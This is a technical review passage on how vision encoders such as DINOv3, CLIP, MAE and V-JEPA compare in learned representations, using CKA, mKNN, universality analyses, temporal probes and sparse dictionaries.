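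Measured by CKA, DINO and MoCo-v3 were very similar at matching depths and differed mainly in the last three of their twelve blocks of layers. MAE was very different from both, and its layers didn't match theirs at the same depth. The first quarter of MAE resembled the first half of the other two networks. All three encoders have the same width, so width can't explain why DINO and MoCo-v3 scored higher with each other than either did with MAE.

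The objective also seemed to matter more than the architecture. A transformer and a convolutional network that both learned by matching views were more alike than two transformers trained with different objectives, one by matching views and the other by reconstructing pixels. The evidence was weaker for reconstruction models. A transformer and a convolutional network that both reconstructed pixels were clearly more alike than transformers with different objectives only when the compared layers were at different depths.

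The encoders also kept different information. A linear classifier on the final class token reached 77.8% accuracy on ImageNet with DINO, 76.3% with MoCo-v3 and 67.7% with MAE. Using the class tokens from all layers raised MAE's accuracy to 70.1%, so some of the information missing from its final token was in earlier layers. The same change slightly lowered accuracy for DINO and MoCo-v3.

Shekhar and colleagues then trained an image generator to reconstruct photographs from an encoder's vector alone. Any property that varies between images generated from the same vector must be missing from that vector. The direction an object faced varied with vectors from the view-matching encoders but not with MAE's. View matching had removed the difference between left and right, probably because training often mirrors one of the views.

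A fourth encoder, MSN, matches views but also hides patches of one of them. It resembled the other view-matching encoders more than it resembled MAE, so hiding patches alone doesn't make an encoder similar to MAE. The prediction target seems to matter more. DINOv3 and V-JEPA both hide patches and predict vectors, but the study includes neither.

### Sixty-four encoders on 23 datasets

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compares 64 encoders. Thirty were trained on category labels, 20 were self-supervised (including DINO, DINOv2 and MAE), and 14 were trained on images with text (including CLIP and SigLIP). The paper reports linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of encoders on each of 23 datasets, which range from ImageNet to photographs of flowers, satellite images and tissue samples.

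The encoders clustered mainly by training objective, with no obvious clusters by architecture or size. The image-text encoders formed one cluster and most of the self-supervised encoders formed another. Image-text encoders were the most alike, even across architectures. Self-supervised encoders were less alike, which is unsurprising because their training tasks are as different as matching views, solving jigsaw puzzles and reconstructing pixels.

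However, the training objective was closely tied to the training data. Every image-text encoder learned from at least 400 million captioned images and none learned from ImageNet, while 16 of the 20 self-supervised encoders learned only from ImageNet. Image-text encoders may therefore be alike partly because they learned from similar web images.

### Why a similarity may not carry over to other images

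Two encoders can be similar on one dataset and dissimilar on another, because CKA depends on how the images in the dataset differ. Suppose both encoders represent whether a photograph shows an animal or a vehicle, and this difference has a variance of 9. One encoder also represents colour and the other shape, each with a variance of 1, and the three properties are unrelated. On a mixed set of photographs, linear CKA is 9²/(9² + 1²) = 81/82, or 0.99. On photographs of animals only, one encoder's representation varies only with colour and the other's only with shape, so CKA is 0.

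The similarity between real encoders also depends on the dataset used to compare them. Ciernik and colleagues found that encoders trained on labels were very similar to each other on photographs of pets but much less so on ImageNet. Across all encoders, similarity varied least between datasets for pairs whose average similarity was very high or very low, and most for pairs in the middle.

They therefore also checked whether the relative similarities stay the same across datasets. For each pair of datasets, they correlated the 2,016 CKA scores from one with the 2,016 from the other. If three pairs of encoders score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on ImageNet and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 on flowers, the correlation is 1, because the pairs keep their relative positions. The correlation averaged 0.756 over all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Medical images and aircraft photographs had the lowest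 correlations with the other datasets.

The correlation was highest among self-supervised encoders and lowest between image-text encoders and those trained on labels. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie an encoder to the categories in its training data, so its similarity to other encoders changes when those categories are absent. Self-supervised encoders don't depend on such categories. To check the result, the researchers compared six encoders, one ResNet-50 and one ViT-L for each type of objective, with all the others. For both architectures, similarities to self-supervised encoders were again the most stable.

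They mention the variety of self-supervised tasks as another possible reason. This variety could raise the correlation without making the similarities more stable across datasets, because a correlation depends on how widely the values are spread. Suppose every CKA score shifts at random between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the underlying similarities in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is about 0.94. If they have a standard deviation of 0.05, it is only 0.5. Image-text encoders are all quite similar to each other, so they may have a low correlation even if their similarities are as stable as those of self-supervised encoders.

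The link between accuracy and similarity also depended on the dataset. On photographs of a single kind of thing, such as flowers or pets, encoders with similar accuracy had similar representations, and no accurate pair was dissimilar. On ImageNet, many pairs were accurate but dissimilar. Ciernik and colleagues think that varied photographs allow several successful strategies, because an encoder can also use the background to recognise an object, while telling closely related flowers apart leaves fewer options. So the 78-model experiment's finding that stronger models were more alike on photographs of scenes may not hold for other images.

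### Dimensions that recur across 162 models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) breaks the representations of 162 vision models into parts to find out what the models have in common. It uses 22,248 photographs from the THINGS collection, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. The models include CLIP and the original DINO, but not DINOv2, DINOv3 or V-JEPA.

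For each model, they computed a table S of similarities between all pairs of images, using vectors from the layer before the output. They then looked for a table W with 50 columns and no negative entries such that

Sᵢⱼ ≈ Σₖ Wᵢₖ Wⱼₖ.

Each column is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each image belongs to it. If one dimension groups pictures of food, two pictures of food both have high entries in it, which increases their similarity. Because no entry is negative, one dimension can't cancel out the similarity that another adds.

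Every dimension of one model was then paired with exactly one dimension of another to give the best overall match. The score for a pair is the squared cosine between the two columns, calibrated by shuffling the images. A dimension's universality is the average of its scores across the other 161 models.

Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The ceiling is below 1 because repeated runs of the procedure on the same model find slightly different dimensions. Agreement between these runs was typically 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of the ceiling. Most models had both widely shared dimensions and dimensions with few counterparts in other models.

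The average over all trained models was 0.196, compared with 0.030 for random noise and 0.047 for untrained networks. But when Mahner and colleagues compared untrained networks only with each other, the average was 0.223, slightly higher than among trained models. So networks that process the same images can share dimensions without having learned anything. Training replaces these dimensions with different ones, which trained models also share.

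### When "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Mahner and colleagues averaged universality over each model's 50 dimensions and compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect:

| What differs | What stays the same | Models | Size of the effect | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of task (semantic, 3D, geometric or 2D) | ResNet-50, Taskonomy images | 23 | 60% of variation | below 0.001 |
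| Contrastive or other self-supervised objective | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10 | 1.76 standard deviations | 0.065 |
| SimCLR, CLIP or both combined (SLIP) | vision transformers, 15 million captioned images | 9 | 38% of variation | 0.43 |
| Architecture | classification of ImageNet-1k | 64 | 7% of variation | 0.33 |
| ImageNet-1k or the larger ImageNet-21k | architecture family | 12 | 0.18 standard deviations | above 0.99 |

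They conclude that no single factor, including the objective, accounts for universality. However, the clearest result comes from comparing objectives. For the Taskonomy benchmark, researchers trained the same network on the same images for different tasks. Networks that learned to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on 2D tasks such as removing noise had the least universal. All the Taskonomy networks scored well below the average for the full set, probably because each had learned only one narrow task.

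The next two comparisons show large effects but include few models. Contrastive encoders scored 1.76 standard deviations higher than those trained on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles or recognising how an image had been rotated, which is a very large difference by the usual conventions. The p-values in the table are corrected for multiple tests, apparently by multiplying each one by five. Without the correction, this comparison would have a p-value of about 0.013.

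The comparison of SimCLR, CLIP and SLIP is the most relevant to captions because all nine encoders learned from the same collection of images. SimCLR is a contrastive method that matches two views of an image without using text. The CLIP encoders had lower universality than the other two groups, but with three encoders per objective, the test had little chance of detecting an effect. The objective accounted for an estimated 38% of the variation, and it would have had to account for about 69% to be significant after the correction. The result is compatible with either no effect or a large one.

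Even if the training objective truly had no effect on universality, encoders with different objectives could still learn different representations. Suppose ten CLIP-type and ten DINO-type encoders each have 50 dimensions. Each encoder shares 25 of them with all the others and the remaining 25 only with the nine others of its type. The dimensions common to all score 1 for universality and the rest score 9/19, or 0.47, so every encoder averages 0.74. Both types have the same average universality even though the objective determines half of each representation.

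The findings of Mahner and colleagues and Ciernik and colleagues are therefore compatible. Ciernik and colleagues studied which encoders resemble each other, and found that the training objective separated them most clearly. Universality, by contrast, measures how typical an encoder is of a whole collection. About three-quarters of the 162 models are classed as supervised, so an encoder can also score low because the collection contains few of its kind. This might partly explain why CLIP scored lower than SimCLR.

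Universality was almost uncorrelated with ImageNet accuracy (−0.04, for 101 models) and with the number of parameters (0.08). This seems to contradict the platonic representation hypothesis, but strong models could become more like each other without becoming more like the average of a collection that includes many weak ones.

Seven CLIP encoders with the same architecture but trained on different web datasets had unusually similar universality scores. This fits the finding that image-text encoders are alike whatever their training data. But the training data can matter when it is narrow. Of four networks with the same architecture and self-supervised objective, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056 and the one trained on ImageNet scored 0.106.

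### What the shared dimensions represent

The most widely shared dimensions mostly represent kinds of object. Mahner and colleagues showed online participants the 64 images that belonged most strongly to a dimension and asked what the images had in common. Participants found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal. They judged that 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped images by meaning, such as animals or food, sometimes together with a visual property. The share of purely visual dimensions, such as colour or texture, was about the same at every level of universality.

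An analysis without human raters gave a similar result. Differences between object categories accounted for about 78% of the variation in the most universal tenth of the dimensions, compared with about 29% in the least universal tenth. The choice of photographs favours this result to some extent, because THINGS has many categories with few images in each. The researchers also looked for agreement within single categories, but 12 images per category were too few to measure it. The study therefore doesn't show whether encoders agree on finer detail, such as which two terriers look most alike.

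Removing a dimension with few counterparts in other models reduced the fit to the model's similarity table about as much, on average, as removing a universal one. So a large part of what determines which images an encoder represents as similar is specific to that encoder, or at least not widely shared.

Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting macaque brain activity and human choices. Across the 162 models, average universality had a correlation of 0.74 with how well a model's dimensions predicted activity in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. It had a correlation of 0.76 with how well they predicted which of three objects people picked as least like the others. For each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of these choices and the less universal half 37%, with 33% expected by chance.

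To test the link in the other direction, the researchers compared nine models before and after further training to match human similarity judgments. Universality rose in eight of them, from an average of 0.203 to 0.258. Mahner and colleagues suggest that trained models and brains converge on the same conceptual structure. They also note that their collection favours models built for tasks people find useful, so some of the agreement may come from the choice of tasks.

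### The same web images with and without captions

CLIP and DINOv2 differ in both objective and data, so CLIP's advantage on some tasks could come from either. Fan, Tong and colleagues separated the two in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) by training both kinds of encoder on the same 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP's data. The CLIP encoders also received the captions, while the encoders trained with DINOv2's method, called Web-DINO, received only the images. Both kinds ranged from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters.

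The researchers froze each encoder, connected it to the same language model and asked questions about images from 16 benchmarks. CLIP mostly stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters. Web-DINO kept improving and scored higher on average than CLIP from 5 billion parameters up. At 7 billion parameters, after training on 8 billion images, it also matched CLIP on questions about charts and text within images. Web-DINO models trained only on ImageNet did worse and did not improve with size. Much of the earlier gap between CLIP and self-supervised encoders therefore seems to have come from data and scale rather than the lack of captions.

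Web-DINO nevertheless did better on questions that depend on visual detail, while CLIP was generally stronger on text and charts. Fan and colleagues also trained masked autoencoders on the same images. The autoencoders were better than Web-DINO at text and charts at every size, but worse in the other categories. So even with the same data, the objective affected which information was easiest to use. The study doesn't directly compare the vision encoders' representations with each other, so it can't show how similar they were overall.

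A difference in what an encoder learns first may also fade with further training. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (November 2026) compares encoders trained with four objectives, including a self-supervised encoder from the same Web-SSL family and a MetaCLIP encoder, after they continued to learn as part of a model that also processes text. In the smaller of two versions, the self-supervised encoder had the highest average score on questions about images, 0.7 to 1.8 points ahead of the other three. No objective was best in every category, and an encoder that started from random weights did as well as the best of the four.

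Objectives seem to differ more on colour. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) tested how closely eleven encoders match the way people represent colour. The boundaries between colour categories were much the same in all of them. On a finer measure, which controls for the geometry of colour space, masked reconstruction scored well above the other methods. An encoder needs exact colours to rebuild pixels, but can often match captions without them. The eleven encoders also differ in data, size and patch width, so the paper treats the result as an association rather than an effect of the objective.

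### Galaxies instead of web photographs

Most of these tests use photographs of familiar things, which resemble the encoders' training data. Encoders might agree on them because they have all seen many dogs and cars. Borrell and colleagues provide a harder test with their galaxy images, which almost none of the models had encountered in large numbers. The eleven families of model cover most of the objectives discussed so far:

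| Type of training | Families |
|---|---|
| Classification with labels | supervised ViT, ConvNeXt v2 |
| Self-distillation | DINOv3 |
| Latent prediction | I-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 |
| Pixel reconstruction | MAE |
| Images with text | CLIP, LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma |
| Astronomical data only | AstroPT v2 (images), Specformer (spectra) |

Each model gets six accuracy scores for recovering a galaxy's distance, mass and rate of star formation from images by each of two telescopes. A single factor accounted for 87% of the variation in these scores, so a model that was good at recovering one property tended to be good at recovering all three. If each training objective had made models better at a different property, a single factor would probably have explained less of the variation. However, the three properties are related in real galaxies, which also makes the scores rise and fall together.

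Larger models kept their advantage (correlations of 0.59 and 0.51 for the two telescopes) after Borrell and colleagues controlled for model family. The exception was PaliGemma, whose larger versions did no better. They have a bigger language model but the same image encoder, so the size of the image encoder is probably what matters.

The study also compared images of galaxies with their spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. For 18,600 galaxies with both, calibrated mKNN between the image models and the spectrum model rose with accuracy on the physical properties, but calibrated CKA did not. This suggests that the models partly match in which galaxies they represent as similar, although the spectrum model has a different objective, training data and type of input.

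The choice of measure affected the conclusion. In a 2025 version of the study, Duraphe and colleagues used only mKNN and found support for convergence toward a shared representation of galaxies. In the 2026 version, which adds CKA, Borrell and colleagues favour the Aristotelian hypothesis. Neither version isolates the effect of the training objective, because the model families also differ in training data, architecture and size.

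## Does learning from video produce different features from learning from still images?

DINOv3 and CLIP learn from single images, so nothing in their training depends on what happens next. V-JEPA predicts hidden parts of a video clip, which should encourage it to represent motion. Its features should therefore differ from theirs mainly in information about time, such as whether a door is opening or closing, or how fast a ball is rolling. Most of the evidence fits this expectation, but some results depend on how researchers combine the frames of a clip, and some encoders trained on video are no better than an image encoder at telling whether a clip is playing forwards or backwards.

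### What a fair comparison needs

Both encoders have to process the same clips. V-JEPA takes in a whole clip at once, and attention mixes information from all the frames into each token. DINOv3 and CLIP process each frame x separately, so the vector f(x) is the same whatever comes before or after it. To get one vector for the clip, researchers have to pool the frames, most simply by averaging:

v = (1/T) Σₜ f(xₜ).

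Playing a clip backwards reverses the order of its T frame vectors but doesn't change their average, so an averaged DINOv3 vector can't distinguish a door opening from the same clip in reverse, however much detail each frame's vector contains. Joining the frame vectors end to end keeps the order, but 16 frames of width 1,024 give a vector with 16,384 entries, which raises the null baseline of CKA. A third option is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the frozen tokens and include each token's frame number in the input.

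The number of frames also affects the comparison. If V-JEPA receives 16 frames and DINOv3 receives only one, DINOv3 may do worse simply because it has fewer frames to work with.

### Reversed, slowed and mirrored clips

In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) tested what frozen encoders represent about time. They made three altered copies of each of 1,200 clips from Something-Something v2: one reversed, one at half speed and one mirrored. The copies keep the same objects and background, so a probe can't use these to tell a copy from the original. They then used linear probes to classify clips by playback direction (forward or reversed), speed (normal or half) and direction of object motion (left or right). Chance accuracy is 50% on each task.

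| Encoder | Training | Time direction | Speed | Motion direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 (ViT-L) | latent prediction on video | 80.8% | 81.2% | 98.8% |
| VideoMAE (ViT-L) | pixel reconstruction on video | 65.1% | 76.8% | 95.7% |
| ViCLIP (ViT-L) | matching videos to text | 56.9% | 70.3% | 97.5% |
| SigLIP | matching images to text | 65.3% | 73.5% | 97.4% |

V-JEPA did best on all three, but the encoders differed little on motion direction. An object that moves to the right usually starts on the left, so its direction can often be predicted from its starting position. An image encoder can represent that position without representing any motion.

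SigLIP also scored above chance on the other two tests, because the probe had access to the order of the frames. A probe could learn, for example, that a cup usually stands upright before it lies on its side. A probe may be able to detect speed in a similar way, since a half-speed copy with the same number of frames shows less of the action.

A harder speed test produced a much larger gap. Each of its 540 items showed two copies of the same clip in one picture, and the probe had to decide whether one copy was faster than the other, slower or the same speed. The probe was right 86.7% of the time with V-JEPA and 36.4% with SigLIP, where chance is 33.3%. These tests don't include DINOv3 or CLIP, so SigLIP is the only image encoder with measured scores.

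### Where the encoders store time

One part of the analysis does apply to DINOv3 and CLIP, because it follows from processing frames one at a time. Let z be a clip's tokens and z′ the tokens of its altered copy, rearranged so that corresponding positions match. Kim and colleagues split the tokens into content, which the two versions share, and change:

c = ½(z + z′), d = ½(z − z′).

If an encoder processes each frame separately, reversing the clip only reorders the tokens. After the rearrangement, z and z′ are identical, so d is exactly 0. The order of the tokens is then the only source of information about the direction of time.

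In V-JEPA the tokens do change. To find out whether they change in the same way for different clips, Kim and colleagues computed

κ = ‖E[y·d]‖² / E‖d‖²,

where E is the average over clips and y is +1 or −1 depending on the direction of the change. κ is the share of the squared change that all clips have in common. It is 1 if every clip's tokens move by the same vector and about 0.001 if they move in random directions.

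| Encoder | κ, reversal | κ, half speed | κ, mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 (ViT-L) | 0.037 | 0.080 | 0.031 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (ViT-g) | 0.039 | 0.167 | 0.074 |
| VideoMAE | 0.003 | 0.632 | 0.045 |
| ViCLIP | 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.002 |
| SigLIP | none (d = 0) | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Only V-JEPA has a component clearly shared across clips for all three changes. This component is still small, at about 4% of the change for reversal, so most of reversal's effect on V-JEPA's tokens differs from clip to clip.

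VideoMAE has by far the most consistent response to speed. Kim and colleagues estimated the direction of the speed change from eight pairs of clips, then used it to classify new clips. Accuracy was 100% with VideoMAE, compared with 66.3% for V-JEPA's ViT-L and 77.2% for its ViT-g. But VideoMAE did worse than V-JEPA with the linear probe. The eight-pair method averages all of a clip's tokens, while the probe keeps their positions, so the ranking of the two encoders on speed depends on how one reads out the information. V-JEPA was ahead on time direction with both methods.

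Even when an encoder represents speed, a later network may not use that information. Kim and colleagues connected V-JEPA to a language model and trained it on captions and ordinary questions about videos. The language model answered only 33.7% of the 540 speed items correctly, no better than guessing.

### Learning from video is not enough

VideoMAE learned from video but scored no higher than SigLIP on time direction. Its training objective may be the reason, but VideoMAE and V-JEPA also differ in training data, so comparing them doesn't show which difference is responsible.

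Training with text seems to make video encoders retain less information about time. ViCLIP's attention spans all the frames, as V-JEPA's does, but ViCLIP had the lowest score on time direction. Han, Cheng and colleagues found the same effect within one model family in *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026). They trained probes to recognise reversed clips from Something-Something v2, then tested the probes on other videos of irreversible events. With the video encoder InternVideo2, accuracy was 81.1% before the encoder was trained to match videos to text and 49.5% afterwards. Most captions can be matched to a clip without the details that reveal its direction, so CLIP-style training does little to preserve those details.

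V-JEPA reached 85.0% with a ViT-L and 88.8% with a ViT-H, close to the 89.2% that people achieved. DINOv2 scored 50.0%, but that score is weak evidence of what its frame vectors contain. As Han and colleagues define it, the probe computes a weighted sum of the tokens, with weights that depend only on the tokens' content. DINOv2 produces the same tokens for a clip and its reversal, in a different order, so the sum and the answer are the same for both. Since the test shows every video in both directions, the probe is right exactly half the time. Kim and colleagues' SigLIP result suggests that DINOv2 would do somewhat better with a probe that uses the order of the frames.

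### DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 on sports clips

*Temporal vs. Spatial* (Kodathala and Vunnam, 2025) compared DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 on UCF Sports, a collection of broadcast clips of actions such as diving, lifting and golf swings. V-JEPA 2 processed 16 keyframes from each clip together, while DINOv3 processed them one at a time and the results were pooled.

| | DINOv3 | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | 133 | 140 |
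| Nearest neighbour shows the same action | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Silhouette score (separation of the actions, at most 1) | 0.310 | 0.206 |
| Average cosine similarity, same action | 0.497 | 0.781 |
| Average cosine similarity, different actions | 0.081 | 0.671 |
| Spread between actions (standard deviation) | 0.288 | 0.094 |

DINOv3 separated the actions better overall than V-JEPA 2, but its results varied more between actions. With DINOv3, pairs of lifting clips had an average similarity of 0.956, while pairs of walking clips averaged only 0.187. For V-JEPA 2, the averages ranged from 0.716 for running to 0.973 for lifting. Kodathala and Vunnam conclude that DINOv3 recognises poses well but does poorly on actions defined by motion, and that V-JEPA 2 is more reliable across actions.

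V-JEPA 2 may appear reliable because of how similarity was measured. Its similarities are high even between different actions, which suggests that all its vectors share a large component. If we added the same component to every DINOv3 vector, at right angles to the rest and accounting for 64% of the squared length, a cosine similarity of s would become 0.64 + 0.36s. DINOv3's average for different actions would rise from 0.08 to 0.67, walking from 0.19 to 0.71, and lifting from 0.96 to 0.98. The spread would shrink from 0.29 to about 0.10. These values are almost the same as V-JEPA 2's, although the added component contains no information about any clip. Subtracting the average vector before computing similarities, as CKA does, would remove this component.

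The difference in nearest-neighbour accuracy is also too small to rank the encoders: it is about two clips, and DINOv3 failed to process seven of the 140. Many of these actions are recognisable from a single frame, so the test doesn't require much information about time. The keyframes are unevenly spaced, so the apparent speed of a movement changes from one keyframe to the next, which may put V-JEPA 2 at a disadvantage.

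It is also unclear which DINOv3 model Kodathala and Vunnam used. They report using ViT-L, whose vectors have 1,024 entries, but give the vector length as 768, which matches the smaller ViT-B.

### Following points and body parts

Two tracking tasks show a clearer trade-off. In one, a small trained network uses the frozen encoder's tokens to follow marked points through a video. According to *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders*, DINOv2 scored below 40 at both model sizes tested, while video encoders scored above 70.

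The other task is to track parts of the human body without further training. Each patch in a new frame takes its label from the most similar patches in earlier frames, so the result depends directly on which patch tokens are similar. DINOv2 scored 40, while V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE scored below 20.

An arm looks much the same from frame to frame, so an image encoder that gives similar tokens to similar body parts can track it by appearance. When a point on a plain surface looks like the points around it, motion is a better guide. V-JEPA 2's weakness on body parts is more likely to come from having no loss on visible tokens, which V-JEPA 2.1 does have, than from learning from video.

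### Agreement with captions

If video encoders represent time and image encoders don't, video encoders should match descriptions of events much better. *Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,024 ten-second YouTube videos from the VATEX collection, each with ten captions by different people. It compared 85 vision models and variants with language models, using mKNN with k = 10 and the best pair of layers.

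With one caption per video and a Gemma 2 language model, the best image encoder scored about 0.206 from a single frame. Averaging an image encoder's vectors over eight frames raised the best score to about 0.223. VideoMAEv2, a larger successor to VideoMAE, scored highest among the self-supervised models. But other video encoders varied widely, and many scored lower than image encoders applied frame by frame.

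Adding captions raised the scores more than adding frames did. Using ten captions instead of one raised them by about 60% on average, and the highest scores reached nearly 0.4. Zhu and colleagues argue that much of the low agreement in Huh and colleagues' original test came from giving the models too little information about each scene.

They described the effect with a formula for the score at n_f frames and n_c captions:

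score = S − C_f · n_f^(−α) − C_c · n_c^(−β).

S is the score the pair of models would approach with unlimited frames and captions, and the other two terms are the losses from having too few of each. The constants they fitted for the largest DINOv2 model and for VideoMAEv2-Huge give these scores:

| Frames and captions | DINOv2 | VideoMAEv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame, 1 caption | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 16 frames, 1 caption | 0.23 | 0.26 |
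| 16 frames, 10 captions | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Extra frames improve DINOv2's agreement with captions only a little, and the improvement soon levels off, while VideoMAEv2 gains much more. But with 16 frames the two are close, even though averaging DINOv2's vectors discards frame order. Most of the agreement therefore doesn't require information about order and can come from the objects, people and places in a video, which both encoders represent.

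The captions may not require much information about order either. Zhu and colleagues tested language models on sentences about coloured shapes appearing one after another. The models tended to place a sentence closer to one with the same words but the opposite order of events than to one with the same meaning. In another test, on 512 longer videos, changing the order of events in the captions lowered agreement only slightly, although the drop was larger for the vision models that agreed best with text.

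Among self-supervised video encoders, agreement with text also correlated only weakly with accuracy at tracking points, though it correlated strongly with accuracy at recognising actions and significantly with estimating depth and tracking objects. For VideoMAE models fine-tuned to recognise actions, Gröger and colleagues found, as they had for images, that agreement on neighbours held up better after calibration than CKA did.

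These results support distinguishing agreement on objects and scenes from agreement on the order of events. An image encoder and a video encoder can represent largely the same clips as similar in objects and scenes, even if only the video encoder's tokens change when a clip runs backwards.

### Predicting the future from frozen image encoders

An image encoder can also supply the input for a world model, a separate network that predicts how a scene will change, often in response to an action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained world models on top of frozen DINOv2, SigLIP, MAE and ResNet encoders. Each encoder turned the frames of a simulated scene into tokens. A six-layer transformer, the predictor, learned to predict the next frame's tokens from the tokens of past frames and the actions taken. The five simulated tasks included navigating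 a maze, pushing an object and moving a rope.

The researchers tested whether predictors that start from different encoders come to represent the same situations in similar ways. They used the predictor trained on the small DINOv2 encoder as a fixed reference and computed the mKNN between its internal vectors and those of the other predictors during training. Predictors based on larger DINOv2 encoders were similar to the reference from the start. Those based on SigLIP and MAE became more similar to it in most tasks. The ResNet-based predictor stayed much less similar.

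The choice of anchor partly explains the "convergence towards DINOv2". Li and colleagues chose the DINOv2 model as the anchor because it planned best on average, and other DINOv2 models unsurprisingly resemble it. But when they used the SigLIP or MAE predictor as the anchor instead, the transformer-based predictors still resembled each other more than they resembled the ResNet one, so the general pattern doesn't depend on DINOv2.

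The study didn't try the ResNet predictor, the only one based on a convolutional network, as an anchor, so it can't show whether two convolutional encoders would lead to similar predictors. The ResNet model also planned poorly, succeeding 26% and 30% of the time on two tasks where the anchor reached 90%. In the maze, where it succeeded 76% of the time, its vectors moved towards those of the transformers on a two-dimensional map. Its low similarity may therefore reflect poor performance as much as architecture.

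To test whether the predictors had simply inherited their similarity from the encoders, Li and colleagues compared the frozen encoders with each other, then did the same for the predictors after one pass through the training data and after ten. The predictors were usually less alike after one pass than the encoders were, but often became more alike by the tenth. In several cases they also became less like their own encoders over this period, so they weren't returning to the encoders' arrangement of the scenes. The later rise in similarity is therefore evidence that learning to predict the same changes made the predictors more alike. It doesn't show that they ended up more alike than the encoders, and training for up to 50 passes brought no steady further increase.

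Li and colleagues also stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with small trained networks in between. With DINOv2's layers first and SigLIP's last, the stitched predictor succeeded in 90% of maze trials and 62% of trials in a task with a wall. With MAE's layers first, success was above 70% in the maze but at most 2% in the wall task, so the trained connections alone can't explain the successes in the wall task. But stitching can succeed between networks that rely on different information, so even a high success rate is limited evidence of a shared representation.

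The study doesn't include V-JEPA or any other video encoder. It suggests that tokens from separate frames contain enough information for another network to learn simple dynamics, and that networks trained on these tokens can become more alike as they learn. It doesn't show that the image encoders themselves represent motion.

### The missing direct score

There is no known CKA or mKNN score between V-JEPA 2 and either DINOv3 or CLIP on the same video clips. Borrell and colleagues' galaxy study includes all three families, but it uses still images. Zhu and colleagues compared several video models, including the original V-JEPA, with each other and with DINOv2. They found that one cluster of models was closer to language and another did better on geometric tasks, while DINOv2 was similar to models in both.

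Such scores exist for image encoders. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) reports linear CKA on 8,000 photographs of hands. DINOv3 scored 0.558 with CLIP and 0.881 with DINOv2. CLIP and SigLIP 2 had the lowest score, 0.412, although both learned from captions. Probes still recovered physical measurements from these two about equally well. Across all 28 pairs of encoders, the correlation between CKA and the difference in probe accuracy was only 0.03.

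A single CKA score for V-JEPA and DINOv3 could easily miss the difference in how they represent time. In V-JEPA's ViT-L, the change caused by reversing a clip was only about 6% as large as the total variance of the tokens. Suppose, as a simplified example, that V-JEPA had one direction for the type of object, with 94% of the variance, and an unrelated one for the direction of time, with 6%. If DINOv3 had only the first, their linear CKA would be

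0.94 / √(0.94² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.998.

The score would be almost perfect even though DINOv3 represented nothing about the direction of time. If the test set contained only one clip and its reversal, CKA would be undefined, because DINOv3's averaged vectors would be identical for both and subtracting the mean would make them zero.

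## How does a sparse dictionary compare two encoders?

A score such as CKA or mKNN measures how similar two encoders' representations are, but does not identify what they have in common. If DINOv3 and CLIP scored 0.5, they might represent dogs and grass alike but depth and colour differently, or the reverse. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes methods that compare whole representations from methods that look for matching features, which two networks may have even if their representations are not similar overall.

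A sparse dictionary makes this second kind of comparison possible. It is a long list of directions, learned from an encoder's vectors, chosen so that each vector is approximately the sum of a few of them. One direction might be active on patches that show a dog's ear, and another on grass. A feature is one of these directions together with the inputs on which it is active. Mahner and colleagues' 50 dimensions per model served a similar purpose, but a dictionary usually has thousands of directions and can describe single patches.

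### Features as directions

The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, divide it into two claims: a network's vectors consist of features that people can understand separately, and each feature corresponds to a direction. If feature i has the direction wᵢ and is present with strength fᵢ, the vector is

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ.

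For a patch of brown fur in front of grass, the strengths might be 0.9 for fur, 0.4 for brown, 0.3 for grass and 0 for everything else. Only this last step is linear, since detecting fur in pixels takes many non-linear layers. Elhage and colleagues consider this a natural format for a network because the next layer begins with a linear map, which can pick out a feature in one step. In the best-known example, from language, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

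Researchers could read features off directly if each had its own column, but an encoder may represent many more features than it has dimensions. Only d directions in a d-dimensional space can be perpendicular to each other, so storing more than d features requires directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d, so a vector of 1,024 numbers can hold far more than 1,024 features. The overlap causes interference, which means that a readout of one feature also picks up a little of the others.

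*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours in two dimensions. The directions for red, green and blue have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. For a purely red input, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero removes the interference and leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If red and green are both fully present, the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the colours are right but their strengths are halved. If all three are fully present, the directions cancel out and the vector is zero, as if there were no colour. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once.

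Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

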